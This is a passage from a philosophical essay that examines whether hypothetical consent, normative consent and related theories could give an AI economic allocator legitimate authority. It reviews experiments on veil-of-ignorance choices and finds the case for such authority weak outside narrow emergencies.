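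The duty to comply gives no support to an allocator that exists only as a plan, because there is nothing yet to comply with. Rawls adds that people must help to establish just arrangements where none exist, at least when they can do so without giving up much. This might require the retired teacher to vote for a just allocator or spend an afternoon at a public hearing, but it doesn't clearly require the baker to give up his shop, or the architect to accept 90 units of welfare instead of 120. The founders of an allocator would most need help from people who own land, power stations and hospitals. Those people may also be among those who would lose the most, so the duty is likely to be weakest for them.

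The natural duty of justice also doesn't favor one just arrangement over another. If a market with generous transfers would also be just, someone who campaigned for that instead of the allocator would have fulfilled the duty. If the existing legislature and property laws are already reasonably just, people have to comply with them, including the engineers who want to put their system in charge. In that case, the duty counts against installing an allocator without going through the legislature. It protects existing institutions less if they are badly unjust, as the cleaner may think they are.

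Suppose a company simply takes over the power grid and starts assigning electricity. The system now exists, and in one sense it applies to everyone with a light switch. If that were enough, people could create a duty to obey them just by acting before anyone stopped them. A stricter account by Waldron, which Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, describes, would prevent this. Waldron thinks an institution has a claim on people's allegiance if three things are true:

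- It is important for some institution to do justice in the area.
- There should be only one such institution there.
- There are grounds for favoring this particular one over its rivals.

An allocator for apartments could meet the second condition, because two systems might assign the same apartment to different families. It is harder to see why a whole country should have only one system for managing pensions. The third condition is hard for any newcomer to meet, since people already look to legislatures and courts to settle these matters. If two companies had each built a just and competent allocator, a hypothetical agreement to follow "the best system" might not decide between them, but an actual decision, such as a vote in the legislature, could.

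So the natural duty most strongly supports an allocator that is just, already works, and has a legislature's approval. Citizens would then have a duty to follow its assignments even if they had not each agreed to them. But this duty would depend partly on the legislature's actual approval, so showing only that rational people would have chosen the allocator would not establish it.

Even then, it is unclear whether the allocator could use force. Stark says that obligation is necessary but not sufficient for a state to coerce people into following its rules. She also says that hypothetical agreement in a moral theory shows that people have a reason to comply willingly but doesn't justify coercing them. On her account, Rawls's natural duty rests on that kind of agreement, so something else has to justify evicting the baker. Perhaps people may enforce some moral duties whether or not anyone has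 consented, as when a bystander stops an assault, but it isn't obvious that a duty to leave a shop is one of them.

Stark's reply therefore supports only the weakest of the four meanings of "authorize". It may show that there are good reasons to have an allocator. It doesn't show that anyone may install one, or that the allocator would have a right to issue binding directions or enforce them. The natural duty of justice could require people to obey a just allocator that was already in place, but this natural duty is a separate premise, and Simmons rejects it.

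### Simmons on good institutions and particular people

An insurance company can be efficient, charitable and good value without having any right to make people buy its policies. Simmons thinks the same is true of a state. Its merits may be a reason for it to exist, and perhaps for people to support it, but they don't give it a right to rule a particular person. That right has to come from something that has happened between the state and that person, such as her consent.

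Simmons calls an assessment of an institution's general merits "generic" and one of its history with a particular person "transactional". An allocator could do extremely well on the generic assessment and still have authority over only some people. Simmons uses "legitimate" to mean having a right to rule, whereas Stark uses it to mean justified. In Simmons's sense, if the cleaner signed up for the allocator and the teacher didn't, it might be legitimate with respect to the cleaner alone. Simmons accepts that the teacher would have moral reason not to undermine a good institution, but she could leave its servers alone without following its instructions.

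Rawls's natural duty of justice is supposed to explain why people must obey just institutions, but Simmons thinks it begs the question. A general duty to promote justice would require people to support every just institution. If France and Spain both had just allocators, a baker in Lyon would have to support both, and he might do more good by sending money to the needier one than by obeying his own. Rawls avoids this by limiting the duty of compliance to institutions that "apply to us", but he still needs to explain why a just institution may claim obedience from the people it covers. People can also promote justice without obeying any particular institution, such as by speaking out or giving money. Simmons mentions the American pilots who went to China and England to help resist Japanese and German aggression.

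Waldron's conditions answer part of this by explaining why the baker should follow the French allocator rather than the Spanish one when both might issue instructions about his shop. But they don't explain why he has to follow either, unless justice requires a single system that he takes part in.

Immanuel Kant thought that people can't enjoy their rights securely without a common legal order, so everyone has a duty to enter one. Simmons replies that a legal order doesn't need everyone. Most people can set one up and protect one another, and someone who stays out but respects their rights is only a minor threat to them. If an institution could survive only by forcing unwilling people to take part, he would conclude that it had no right to force them, rather than that they had a duty to join.

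How well this reply works depends on what the allocator distributes. The teacher can leave the allocator's pension scheme without depriving anyone else. In a cold week, though, a household that uses as much electricity as it likes may leave a hospital without enough. Simmons could say that the household must take only its fair share, whether or not it recognizes the allocator's authority. But when power is short, people with good intentions can disagree about what a fair share is, and a grid can't run on everyone's separate estimates, so they need a common decision. Kant's argument is most convincing in cases like this.

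Simmons accepts that people have to obey a state if accepting membership is the only way to fulfill some other moral duty. A defender of the allocator could try to show that obeying it is the only way to fulfill such a duty when electricity is short, and perhaps when organs or vaccines are scarce. The argument would have to succeed separately for each good, and it would probably fail for many. It could support an allocator with authority over a few shared resources, but hardly one that ran a whole economy.

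The allocator's defenders can fairly point out that Simmons sets a very high standard. He thinks that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects. If he is right, an allocator without a right to rule might be no less legitimate than the legislature it replaced. This weakens his view as a reason for preferring the status quo, but it doesn't give the allocator any authority. He cites benevolent dictatorship as a case in which justification and legitimacy may conflict, because a dictator can do a great deal of good without having a right to anyone's obedience.

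Simmons also allows that anyone may do certain things in an emergency. If a hospital's generator failed, an allocator with no right to rule might be justified in diverting electricity to the hospital, just as a technician who happened to be at the controls would be. The emergency would justify that particular action, but not a standing power to decide where electricity goes.

### Fox's attempt to recover obligation

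Fox thinks that contract theorists gave up on obligation too easily. He agrees with Stark that hypothetical consent was never meant as a poor substitute for actual consent, but he has three objections to her solution. It abandons the ideal of voluntary government, it brings in political obligation indirectly, through a moral principle that citizens had no part in making, and it leaves unclear why people have to comply with decisions made by imaginary representatives. Fox connects the last objection with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's worry about how moral principles can bind anyone without a divine commander.

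Fox's own theory starts from what the philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls a "practical identity", which is roughly how a person understands herself and what she stands for. He holds that a principle binds someone when it has become part of that identity, so that violating it would damage her understanding of who she is, and this damage serves as a sanction. Hypothetical consent can extend that identity by showing her that principles she already accepts lead to others.

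For example, suppose the architect sees herself as someone who believes that a child's housing should not depend on the parents' luck. A defender shows her that, given this belief, she would agree to an allocator that gave priority to children living in damp rooms. If she then asked a friend at the housing office to move her own family up the list, she would find it hard to reconcile this with how she sees herself. The appeal to hypothetical consent has some force here because it starts from beliefs she really holds, rather than from what she would choose if she had forgotten she was an architect.

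But once she sees where her belief leads, she may decide that she never held it in such a strong form. The argument shows that she can't consistently keep the belief and reject the allocator, but it doesn't settle whether she should drop the belief or accept the allocator. Fox acknowledges the related worry that people could escape a duty by changing how they see themselves. He replies in part that his theory requires only one self-interested motive, a concern to live an intelligible life. That concern is probably common, but many people seem able to live with a lot of inconsistency.

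Fox's theory also makes obligation vary from person to person. A neighbor who believes that people should keep whatever they can earn may have nothing in his identity that commits him to the allocator, so it can't bind him. Fox accepts this and holds that a state is legitimate only with respect to particular citizens. He adds that others may still punish or restrain people who commit moral wrongs, even if the wrongdoers feel no obligation. But ignoring the allocator's assignments is a moral wrong only if there is some independent reason to follow them, which the neighbor denies. At most, then, Fox's theory would give the allocator a right to issue binding directions to the people whose commitments already supported it.

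The number of such people could change over time. Fox wants theorists to work out what identity citizens would need in order to bind themselves to a just state, and he thinks states have a responsibility to promote suitable identities. Giving this responsibility to an allocator that assigned teachers to schools and resources to newspapers would be risky. Simmons objects to theories that base legitimacy on people's loyalty because a state could then increase its legitimacy by indoctrination. Fox has some protection against this objection, since he holds that only a morally justified state can be legitimate and that people should endorse their identities on the basis of reasons. But a benevolent allocator might meet the first requirement and still raise children to see obeying it as part of who they were. Its authority over them as adults would then depend on whether they had ever had a real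 opportunity to think otherwise.

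## The replies that give hypothetical consent force of its own

On Fox's theory, hypothetical consent obliges people only through commitments they already have. Enoch also ties it to people's commitments, but he asks mainly what others may do to someone who hasn't agreed. He thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes affect the answer, despite Dworkin's objection. Estlund gives it force by arguing that a refusal can be void if it is wrong to refuse. If either view worked for an AI allocator, it might save the authority premise, which a defender who adopts Stark's reply has to give up.

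### The unconscious patients

Enoch starts with a case much like Dworkin's bleeding man. An unconscious woman needs a blood transfusion to survive and would have agreed to it, so the doctors may presumably go ahead. He compares her with a Christian Scientist who arrives in the same condition but has a strong religious commitment to refusing transfusions. Neither woman has said anything, and he stipulates that they have equally strong reasons to go on living. He isn't sure it would be wrong to treat the Christian Scientist, but he is confident that the two cases differ morally. The natural way to describe the difference is that one woman would have agreed and the other wouldn't.

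A third patient shows that this description is too simple. He is also unconscious and would have refused treatment because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat him, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic, even though both would have refused.

It doesn't help to ask what the two would have accepted if they had been rational, because we can suppose that a rational version of the man would not fear needles and a rational version of the woman would not be a Christian Scientist. It doesn't help to ask how they would feel afterward either. Her religion might forbid her to accept blood but not teach that it is bad to have received it, so she could wake up perfectly happy.

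Enoch attributes the difference to her commitment being deeper than his fear. The man may see his fear as something he is stuck with and would like to overcome, and he may not want it to determine whether he lives. The woman wants to refuse blood and wants to keep wanting this, because she sees it as part of who she is. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt originated the idea that people identify with a desire when they endorse it through further desires. Giving either patient blood goes against something they would have wanted, but giving it to the woman is also an assault on her self.

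This also explains what changes when a patient passes out. If the man is awake and refusing, the doctors would have to override him and perhaps hold him down. Once he faints, the main problem is gone, but if the Christian Scientist faints, at least one serious problem remains, because the treatment would still violate the beliefs she lives by.

### Consent for whatever reason

According to the Transitivity Argument, hypothetical consent plays no role in justifying an action because the reasons behind the consent provide all the justification. Enoch is willing to accept that the doctors' permission ultimately depends on the patient's reasons for consenting, but he denies that her consent therefore plays no role.

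He compares this with explanations in science. Suppose a drug enters the bloodstream because it dissolves in water. Its physical structure makes it dissolve, but drugs with quite different structures also dissolve and would have entered the bloodstream too. Solubility is therefore a better explanation than any one structure, even though it always depends on some structure.

Similarly, the first patient might have accepted the transfusion because she feared death, felt a duty to her family or obeyed doctors without question. If the doctors may treat her in all of these cases, they only need to know that she would have agreed, not why. Actual consent usually works like this too. A homeowner who lets a neighbor pick her apples has given him permission, whether she was being kind or was tired of sweeping them up.

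The doctors' reasons also differ from the patient's. A doctor who decides not to treat the Christian Scientist probably thinks her doctrine is false. He holds back because she would have refused, and because respecting that refusal is a way of respecting her autonomy.

Someone might still object that only her deep commitments matter and that hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch tests this with a Christian Scientist who is just as committed but weak-willed, and who would have given in and asked for blood if awake. His commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favor of it. Enoch finds the case unclear, but it may differ both from that of a believer who would have held firm and from that of a patient with no such beliefs. If it does, hypothetical consent adds something of its own. This is fairly weak evidence, but he doesn't need much more, because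 defenders of hypothetical consent would get most of what they want even if only the commitments mattered.

His answer works when the condition is "had she been conscious", because waking someone up doesn't change what she cares about, but it works less well when the condition is "had he been rational". If being rational means responding to good reasons, anyone who asks what a rational person would accept is already asking what there is good reason to accept. Enoch notes that this problem may not arise if rationality only means pursuing one's own ends effectively.

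The usual argument for an AI allocator has this problem because its choosers are rational. An agreement based on the allocator's soothing voice would carry no weight, so the reason for agreeing matters a great deal, unlike in the emergency room. The defender could use the thinner idea of rationality and ask what the baker would accept, given his own aims and full information. But then some people would accept the allocator and others wouldn't, so the argument would no longer cover a whole economy.

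### Non-alienation and sovereignty

The remaining objection is that consent is a power and has no effect unless someone uses it. Enoch suggests asking why actual consent matters in a given situation, and then whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. He thinks actual consent often matters because of autonomy, and that autonomy has two sides.

One side of autonomy is non-alienation, or living by one's own deep commitments. The doctors would violate it by giving the Christian Scientist blood. The other side is sovereignty, or having the last say over certain matters. Enoch illustrates it with a family dinner at which his daughter, who is worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy by overriding him on something that is his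 to decide, even though eating salty food isn't one of his deep commitments.

Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect non-alienation, because treating a person as she would have agreed to be treated can respect the values she lives by. But it can't protect sovereignty. If a man has the right to decide about the salt in his diet and has decided, it makes no difference that he would have decided otherwise after talking to a cardiologist.

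Some cases are borderline. An editor who corrects an obvious slip in a composer's score may be respecting her sovereignty even though she never asked for the correction, but he can't claim to be respecting it if she is standing beside him and insisting that the note is right. Enoch takes another example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend a book to anyone who asked but would resent someone taking it without asking. Similarly, residents of a town who would have voted for an allocator could still reasonably resent its being put in charge without a vote.

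The distinction helps explain why hypothetical consent looks so good in the medical examples. An unconscious patient can't have the last say at that moment, so sovereignty matters much less and non-alienation is the main remaining concern. With sex, sovereignty matters so much that hypothetical consent can never replace actual consent. Enoch thinks contracts are also mainly about sovereignty, which may be why Dworkin's dismissal of hypothetical contracts is so convincing.

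Enoch thinks that in politics people care about both sides of autonomy but especially about sovereignty, because politics is partly about who gets to decide. Suppose two groups disagree about a policy, and one forces it on the other and then says the losers' liberty is intact because the policy fits their own deeper commitments. Enoch calls this idea "entirely ludicrous". He allows that fitting everyone's deep commitments would count in favor of an arrangement, but a dictatorship that did this and gave people no say would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that accounts of political authority based on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

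A defender might reply that sovereignty covers only a person's own affairs. Enoch has the last say over the salt in his own dinner, but not over the salt in a soup his whole family will eat. Many of an allocator's decisions are like the soup. The owner of the smelter has no right to the last say over how a city shares its electricity, so overruling him doesn't necessarily violate his sovereignty. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the allocator should have the last say. If a decision belongs to a whole group, the natural conclusion is that the group should make it together.

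Enoch's account leaves a smaller role for hypothetical consent. He points out that consent can matter without making an act permissible. Even if boxing is wrong, punching someone who climbed into the ring willingly is less wrong than punching someone who didn't. Similarly, an allocator that respected people's deep commitments might wrong them less than one that ignored them, even if neither had a right to rule.

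But the allocator would then have to find out which commitments were deep. Enoch warns that people may not want a state diagnosing its citizens in this way. The retired teacher objects to having no say in the economy, and an allocator might class her objection with the Christian Scientist's faith or with the other patient's fear of needles. An allocator that could decide her objection was only a phobia could easily dismiss anyone who opposed it.

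### Earning a living

The same allocation can have a very different moral character for two people who receive it. Suppose a carpenter is deeply committed to earning her living. She has turned down money from her parents, she is proud that strangers pay for her tables, and she would think less of herself if she stopped caring about supporting herself. A parking attendant works only for the wages and doesn't mind where his money comes from. While both are in comas after an accident, an allocator closes the workshop and the parking lot and assigns them the same comfortable income for life.

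On Enoch's account, the fact that the attendant would have agreed helps justify the change, since the change doesn't conflict with anything he lives by and nobody could ask him. The carpenter would have refused because of something central to her. That is a reason not to close her workshop, even if she would be healthier and richer without it, and it doesn't apply to the parking lot.

A third worker might have refused the income only because he panics whenever he has to deal with a new office. He wishes he didn't panic, and he would be relieved to find the paperwork done. He is like the patient who feared needles, so his hypothetical refusal carries much less weight than the carpenter's.

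Once all three wake up, they can decide for themselves. The attendant may ask for his old job back, perhaps only because he dislikes having his life arranged for him. He has no deep commitment to parking cars, but he can object in the same way as Enoch at the dinner table. The allocator can't answer him by pointing out that he would have agreed last week.

A veil of ignorance removes the difference between the carpenter and the attendant. Someone behind it doesn't know whether she cares about earning her living, though she may know that some people do. Suppose the allocator's plan would raise the welfare of nine people in ten by 20 units and lower the welfare of the remaining tenth, who are like the carpenter, by 50. A chooser with an equal chance of being anyone expects to gain 13 units (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50), so she accepts. The defender then says that the carpenter would have agreed.

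On Enoch's account, hypothetical consent matters because it reflects what a particular person cares about most. A veil of ignorance hides those commitments from her, so an agreement behind it can't have this kind of force. It is like trying to find out whether a Christian Scientist would accept a blood transfusion by asking what she would choose if she had forgotten her religion. She would presumably accept it, as most people would, but her doctors would learn nothing about her in particular.

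Rawls could reply that the veil of ignorance is there to make the choice fair, not to reveal anyone's personal commitments. He could add that his parties know they may turn out to have deep convictions, which is why they insist on liberty of conscience. They would probably protect the Christian Scientist's right to refuse blood, and they might protect the carpenter's right to keep working. Both points seem right. But a rule protects the carpenter's choice by letting the actual carpenter choose, so it is of little use to someone who wants to rely on her hypothetical consent.

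A thinner veil of ignorance would not solve the problem by itself. The people in Dworkin's insurance market know their ambitions, so the carpenter could consider her commitment when deciding what to buy. But Dworkin then uses the average coverage people would buy, which barely reflects her commitment.

### When a refusal is void

Estlund's theory doesn't depend on what the carpenter cares about most. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2008) begins with an asymmetry in how people think about consent. An agreement to obey made at gunpoint is void, and many people think an agreement to become a slave is also void, even if the person really wants it. So consent creates authority only if it meets certain standards, but people usually assume that refusing consent prevents authority however bad the refusal is.

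Estlund asks why a refusal couldn't be void, as consent can be. If it were, people would be under the authority they had refused, just as if they had validly consented. On this view, which he calls *normative consent*, a person is under an authority if it would be wrong for her to refuse it if asked and her refusal would be void.

Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. It would be wrong for Joe to refuse. But if authority requires consent, he can escape hers by refusing anyway, and he would be free of it only because, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund finds this implausible and concludes that Joe has to obey her whether he agrees or not.

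This is authority in the full sense, rather than good advice, because Joe should obey the flight attendant even when she makes some mistakes. Suppose she tells him to get bandages from an overhead compartment, and he correctly thinks it would be wiser to look for fresh water first. He should still get the bandages, unless the stakes are especially high.

It also doesn't matter whether she asked for his agreement. If Joe would be under her authority whether he said yes or no, Estlund sees no reason why he should escape it because nobody asked him. This would help the case for an allocator that had never asked most people for their consent.

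However, some wrongful refusals still count. If a man has often lent a friend his car and now asks to borrow hers for an evening, she may be wrong to refuse, but he still may not take it. A refusal of sex always counts, even in the unusual case where refusing breaks a promise. But a roommate who never lets anyone play music eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund admits he doesn't know what separates these cases, but he suggests it may matter whether ignoring the refusal would let someone interfere with a person or her property. Being under authority gives a person a duty but doesn't permit anyone else to do anything.

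Estlund therefore distinguishes authority from legitimacy. In his terms, commands are legitimate when the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. He leaves open whether enforcement requires actual consent. If the allocator gave the baker's premises to a clinic, normative consent might give the baker a duty to leave, but it would not permit anyone to remove him.

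Estlund draws the line in an awkward place. A friend who borrows a car for an evening imposes a small burden, while an authority that can order someone to hand over a shop or a third of her income imposes a very large one. If a wrongful refusal is enough to stop the friend, it is hard to see why it isn't enough to stop the authority. Estlund can reply that the baker keeps his shop until he chooses to comply. That is a real difference, but a baker who takes his duties seriously would comply and lose the shop anyway.

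### Whether the wrongness of refusing adds anything

Gopal Sreenivasan's 2009 critical commentary on normative consent is one of several works that Enoch cites as arguing that the reasons behind hypothetical consent, not the consent itself, provide the justification. In Joe's case, people are bleeding, the flight attendant has the training to help them, and she needs someone to follow her instructions. These facts make it wrong for Joe to refuse, but they also seem to explain why he has to obey her, without any appeal to consent.

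Estlund (2005) had already answered this kind of objection in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*. He separates the question of whether it would be wrong to refuse a new authority from the question of whether any authority exists. Joe can answer the first even if he believes that nobody has authority over him yet. Estlund also argues that one step in the objection is invalid. The facts about the crash are enough to make refusal wrong, and the wrongness of refusing is enough to give the flight attendant authority, but it doesn't follow that the facts about the crash would be enough on their own to give the attendant authority.

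One of his examples is a driver who asks a passenger to follow her instructions about taking care of the car. Refusing might be wrong because it would be so rude. Rudeness isn't an obvious source of authority, so here the question about refusing does seem to add something. But a refusal can be rude only if someone has asked. If the driver never asks, it is odd to say that the passenger has to obey her because saying no *would have been* rude. The example seems to support authority based on a real request more than authority based on an imagined one.

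A better example for Estlund is a state that collects taxes for national defense and tries to share the cost fairly but sometimes gets it wrong. A duty to pay one's fair share doesn't explain why anyone should pay a bill that is slightly too high. But it might be wrong to refuse to accept a state that makes an honest and competent effort, and accepting it would mean paying some mistaken bills. An allocator would also make mistakes, so its defenders could use the same argument. A critic can reply that people need a common scheme and any scheme will make mistakes, which already explains why they should pay.

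Enoch thinks normative consent is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument because its hypothetical condition is moral. The doctors ask what the patient would have said if she had been awake, whereas Estlund asks what Joe would have said if he had acted rightly. A supporter of normative consent could reply that an emergency, unfairness or rudeness can each make a refusal wrong, and that authority follows in each case, much as different structures can make a drug soluble. But the patient's consent counted even if her reasons for it were silly, and only good reasons can make a refusal wrong. Asking whether a refusal would be wrong therefore already involves asking about the reasons, so the critics seem to have the stronger case.

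Edmundson (2011) argues that normative consent doesn't have enough of the virtues of ordinary consent to vindicate political obligation. Most obviously, it doesn't give people the power to refuse. People value consent largely because they can withhold it, but under normative consent a refusal has no effect in exactly the cases where the theory is needed.

Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, agrees that where his critics say there is not much argument, there generally isn't. Edmundson had pointed out that Estlund relies partly on a burden of proof to defend normative consent against simpler theories, and Richardson had noted that he says little about the idea of autonomy on which his theory seems to depend. Estlund defends this way of building theories, in which a philosopher adopts an attractive step provisionally, sees what follows, and examines the step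 more closely if the results look promising. That is a sensible way to do philosophy, but a country would want firmer grounds before it put an AI system in charge of its economy.

### A famine and a prosperous country

Even if normative consent works, it supports an AI allocator only if refusing the allocator would be wrong. The best case for this is an emergency like Joe's. Suppose the harvest has failed and a country has just enough grain to feed everyone until the next harvest, provided trucks take it to the right towns in the right order. The government and the relief agencies have tried to organize the deliveries and failed, and only the allocator can do it. It asks a truck driver to follow its directions until then.

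If she has no good reason to refuse, her refusal looks as bad as Joe's. If the allocator later sends her to a town she correctly thinks could wait another two days, she should probably still go. If thousands of drivers each changed the route when they thought best, they would bring back the chaos the allocator had ended. So in a famine that only the allocator can end, Estlund's theory gives it real authority, including over people who never agreed.

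But that authority covers only grain and trucks, and it ends when the emergency does. The driver would do nothing wrong by refusing to let the allocator choose her apartment or govern her for the rest of her life.

The company that owned the allocator might refuse to end the famine unless people accepted the allocator's permanent rule over the whole economy. Saying no might then be wrong, because it might condemn millions to starve. But if people said yes, they would be agreeing under threat, which is a standard reason for treating consent as void. It would be very strange if people's refusal gave the company more authority than their agreement would. A defender of normative consent therefore has to say that threats can't make a refusal void, even when they make it wrong.

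The driver also needs some reason to believe that the allocator can end the famine. Estlund applies normative consent to juries and democracies because he thinks they serve urgent collective tasks and people can publicly see that they have a decent tendency to decide well. An allocator with no record might be the only thing that could end the famine, but a driver who doubted this would not clearly be wrong to refuse. Her doubts would be much harder to defend once the allocator had fed three provinces and inspectors from rival parties had checked the warehouses.

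Now take a prosperous country where nobody is starving, and suppose, as in the earlier example, that a good allocator that nobody could dismiss would double the welfare of the worse-off half and help everyone else too. The gain would be very large, but its size alone doesn't make it wrong to refuse. Estlund argues similarly that even if someone's religion is true and a temple to its god might be of great value, other people don't have to obey his orders to help build it.

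The retired teacher in this country isn't like Joe, because nobody will die if she says no. She may well have a duty to help people such as the cleaner in the damp room, but she can do that by voting for higher housing benefits or for an allocator that people can dismiss. She would be wrong to refuse every way of helping, but it is much harder to show that she would be wrong to refuse the one that permanently takes away her say.

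Intermediate cases are harder. If the cleaner's children were getting seriously ill and every other remedy had failed, it might be wrong to reject an allocator that assigned empty apartments, even in a rich country. But the duty to agree would come from the children's need for a dry home, so it would cover only an allocator for apartments, not one that also decided who made films and who made insulin.

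### Knowing better and being in charge

On Estlund's view, the allocator would not gain authority just by making better decisions than anyone else, though its defenders may think this is the obvious argument for it. He accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer authority from that. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People have good reason to listen to a surgeon, but her right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent.

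But people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Estlund thinks that a political justification has to be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. A man who believes that his race has a right to rule others can't block a justification by rejecting it, because his point of view isn't qualified, but a point of view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope knew God's will, that wouldn't entitle anyone to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

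Estlund applies this to an imaginary community called Prejuria, which has no courts. In one version, the church fathers meet and announce who should receive what punishment. In another, a group of citizens picks six people at random to hear each case. The church fathers might judge more accurately than the juries. But people can reasonably doubt that they would be better than no system at all, so it isn't wrong to refuse their authority. Estlund thinks nobody could reasonably have the same doubt about a well-designed jury system.

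An AI allocator could be in either position, depending on what it was deciding. It could demonstrate some of its skills in public, such as by predicting electricity demand or getting grain to towns before their shops ran out. After a few years, it might be unreasonable to deny that having it run a power grid was better than having no one run it. But this record couldn't show that it was right to give the baker's premises to a clinic, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much his shop should count. Estlund says that the standard of justice by which people judge an institution's decisions probably has to be generally acceptable too, so on questions like this the allocator would be closer to the church fathers than to a jury.

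Assuming that the allocator is competent and benevolent doesn't remove this problem, because it can be both without everyone having reason to believe it. A defender could also assume that everyone knows it is both. The teacher would then have no doubts about its competence or motives, but her main objection doesn't depend on those doubts. She can agree that the allocator knows better and still want a say, just as a patient can trust her surgeon's judgment and still refuse the operation.

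## How anyone could know what people would agree to

Rawls and Harsanyi each worked out what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance by thinking about it, and they disagreed. Defenders of an AI allocator who rely on the agreement premise need a better way to find out. Researchers have tried putting people in conditions like the ones philosophers describe, and more recently have proposed using AI systems to estimate what people would agree to.

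The people in these studies might agree to a principle, such as that nobody should fall below a minimum income, to an outcome, such as that a particular family gets a vacant apartment, or to a ruler, which means letting someone else make such decisions from then on. The agreement premise is that people would agree to a ruler, but most of the evidence is about principles, which very different institutions could satisfy.

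### Groups choosing an income rule

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey 1987), tested Rawls's predictions that people in something like the original position would agree unanimously and that they would choose the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) reports on 98 such experiments with university students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

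In the basic version, five students learned about several rules for distributing income. One rule, the experimenters' version of the difference principle, maximized the lowest income. Another maximized the average income. Two more also maximized the average, but one guaranteed a minimum income and the other limited the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The students discussed the rules, usually for about 25 minutes, and tried to agree on one. The experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted the group's rule, randomly assigned each student an income from it, and paid them accordingly. If the group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

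The results strongly supported the prediction about unanimity. All 76 groups that had to agree and had no time limit reached agreement. Seven other groups failed to agree, but they were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly made students vote after five minutes.

The prediction about the difference principle was badly wrong. Only one of the 81 groups that chose a rule chose to maximize the lowest income. Ten chose the highest average, which was roughly Harsanyi's answer, and about 78% chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. The students wanted to protect people from destitution but also to reward work and leave room to get rich. Rawls later accepted that a view of justice could be reasonable if it replaced the difference principle with a guaranteed minimum, though he still preferred his own.

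Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the difference principle more attractive. In some versions of their experiment, they lowered the worst incomes and raised the best ones. In others, they gave each student a $40 credit and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it, since people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. They also ran a version without any mention of justice, in case students were trying to please them. Only one group in the entire series chose the difference principle, so none of these changes can have made it much more popular.

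The groups did disagree about how high the guaranteed minimum should be. Converted to yearly incomes, it averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities and $19,700 in Warsaw, and it also varied a lot between groups at the same university. Because of such differences, groups that agree on the principle could still make different choices about an allocator. In the earlier worked example, the worst outcome was 40 under markets, 30 under an allocator that people could dismiss and 0 under one they couldn't, while the expected average was lowest under markets and highest under the allocator they couldn't dismiss. Suppose a group wants the highest expected average but won't accept any option whose worst outcome is below its minimum. If the minimum is 35, it has to keep markets. If the minimum is 25, it takes the allocator it can dismiss. It takes the other allocator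 only if it sets no minimum above 0.

It is also unclear how well the experiments reproduced the veil of ignorance. The students didn't know which income they would get, but they knew who they were. One told his group that he was "planning to be making a hell of a lot of money" by the time he was over fifty. Frohlich and Oppenheimer recognized this problem and compared groups from different backgrounds. Under the same basic conditions, 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a guaranteed minimum. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few groups the comparison could easily have missed a real one. The comparison also included only students, though the Polish and North American students had quite different attitudes.

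The stakes were also small, and the experimenters accepted that they couldn't fully fix this. A person might reasonably gamble with an afternoon's pay but not with her income for life.

Still, these experiments partly address one difficulty with Stark's defense of Rawls, that nobody has actually made the choice behind the veil. These groups made a similar choice, but they chose a rule for paying themselves once, and nobody asked them to put anyone in charge.

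### Choosing how an AI assistant should behave

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues ran five studies with real incentives and a total of 2,508 participants. The participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group, and some of them didn't know their own position in the group when they chose.

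In one game described by Google DeepMind (2023), the researchers' employer, each member of a group harvested trees in a separate field, and some fields had many more trees than others. The assistant could follow the principle of maximizing the group's total harvest, which meant mostly helping in the dense fields, or that of helping the people with sparse fields. Participants behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off than participants who knew their positions were. They were also more likely to keep their choice after they learned their positions and had a selfish reason to change it.

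This result differs from those of the earlier experiments, in which almost nobody gave absolute priority to the worst-off, probably because the participants had different options. The harvesting game didn't offer a high total with a guaranteed minimum, so a person who wanted that might have chosen to help the worst-off as the closest alternative. Participants' choices in the game therefore don't show that they would accept the difference principle for a whole society.

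Weidinger and colleagues also found that neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained people's choices, and that people behind the veil were more likely to mention fairness unprompted. This gives some support to the view that the veil makes people more impartial, but it is a problem for the contract argument. If people choose a principle because they already think it is fair, Dworkin can repeat that their choice only illustrates the argument from fairness.

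In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, the researchers caution that they tested a very specific situation and that it would be good to see whether the results hold for other uses of AI and in other regions and cultures. The situation is also an easy one for an AI, because an assistant that chooses whose trees to cut distributes only its own labor and takes nothing from anyone. An allocator, however, would take the baker's premises and give them to a clinic. A participant could let the assistant help whoever had the worst field but refuse to let it reassign the fields.

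*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) came somewhat closer to that kind of decision. Groups played an online investment game in which each player decided how much of an initial sum to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a redistribution rule determined how much each player got back. The researchers trained an AI system to design a rule that players would vote for, and people then played under that rule and under rules designed by humans. The AI system's rule reduced the initial inequality and penalized players who contributed little, and a majority preferred it.

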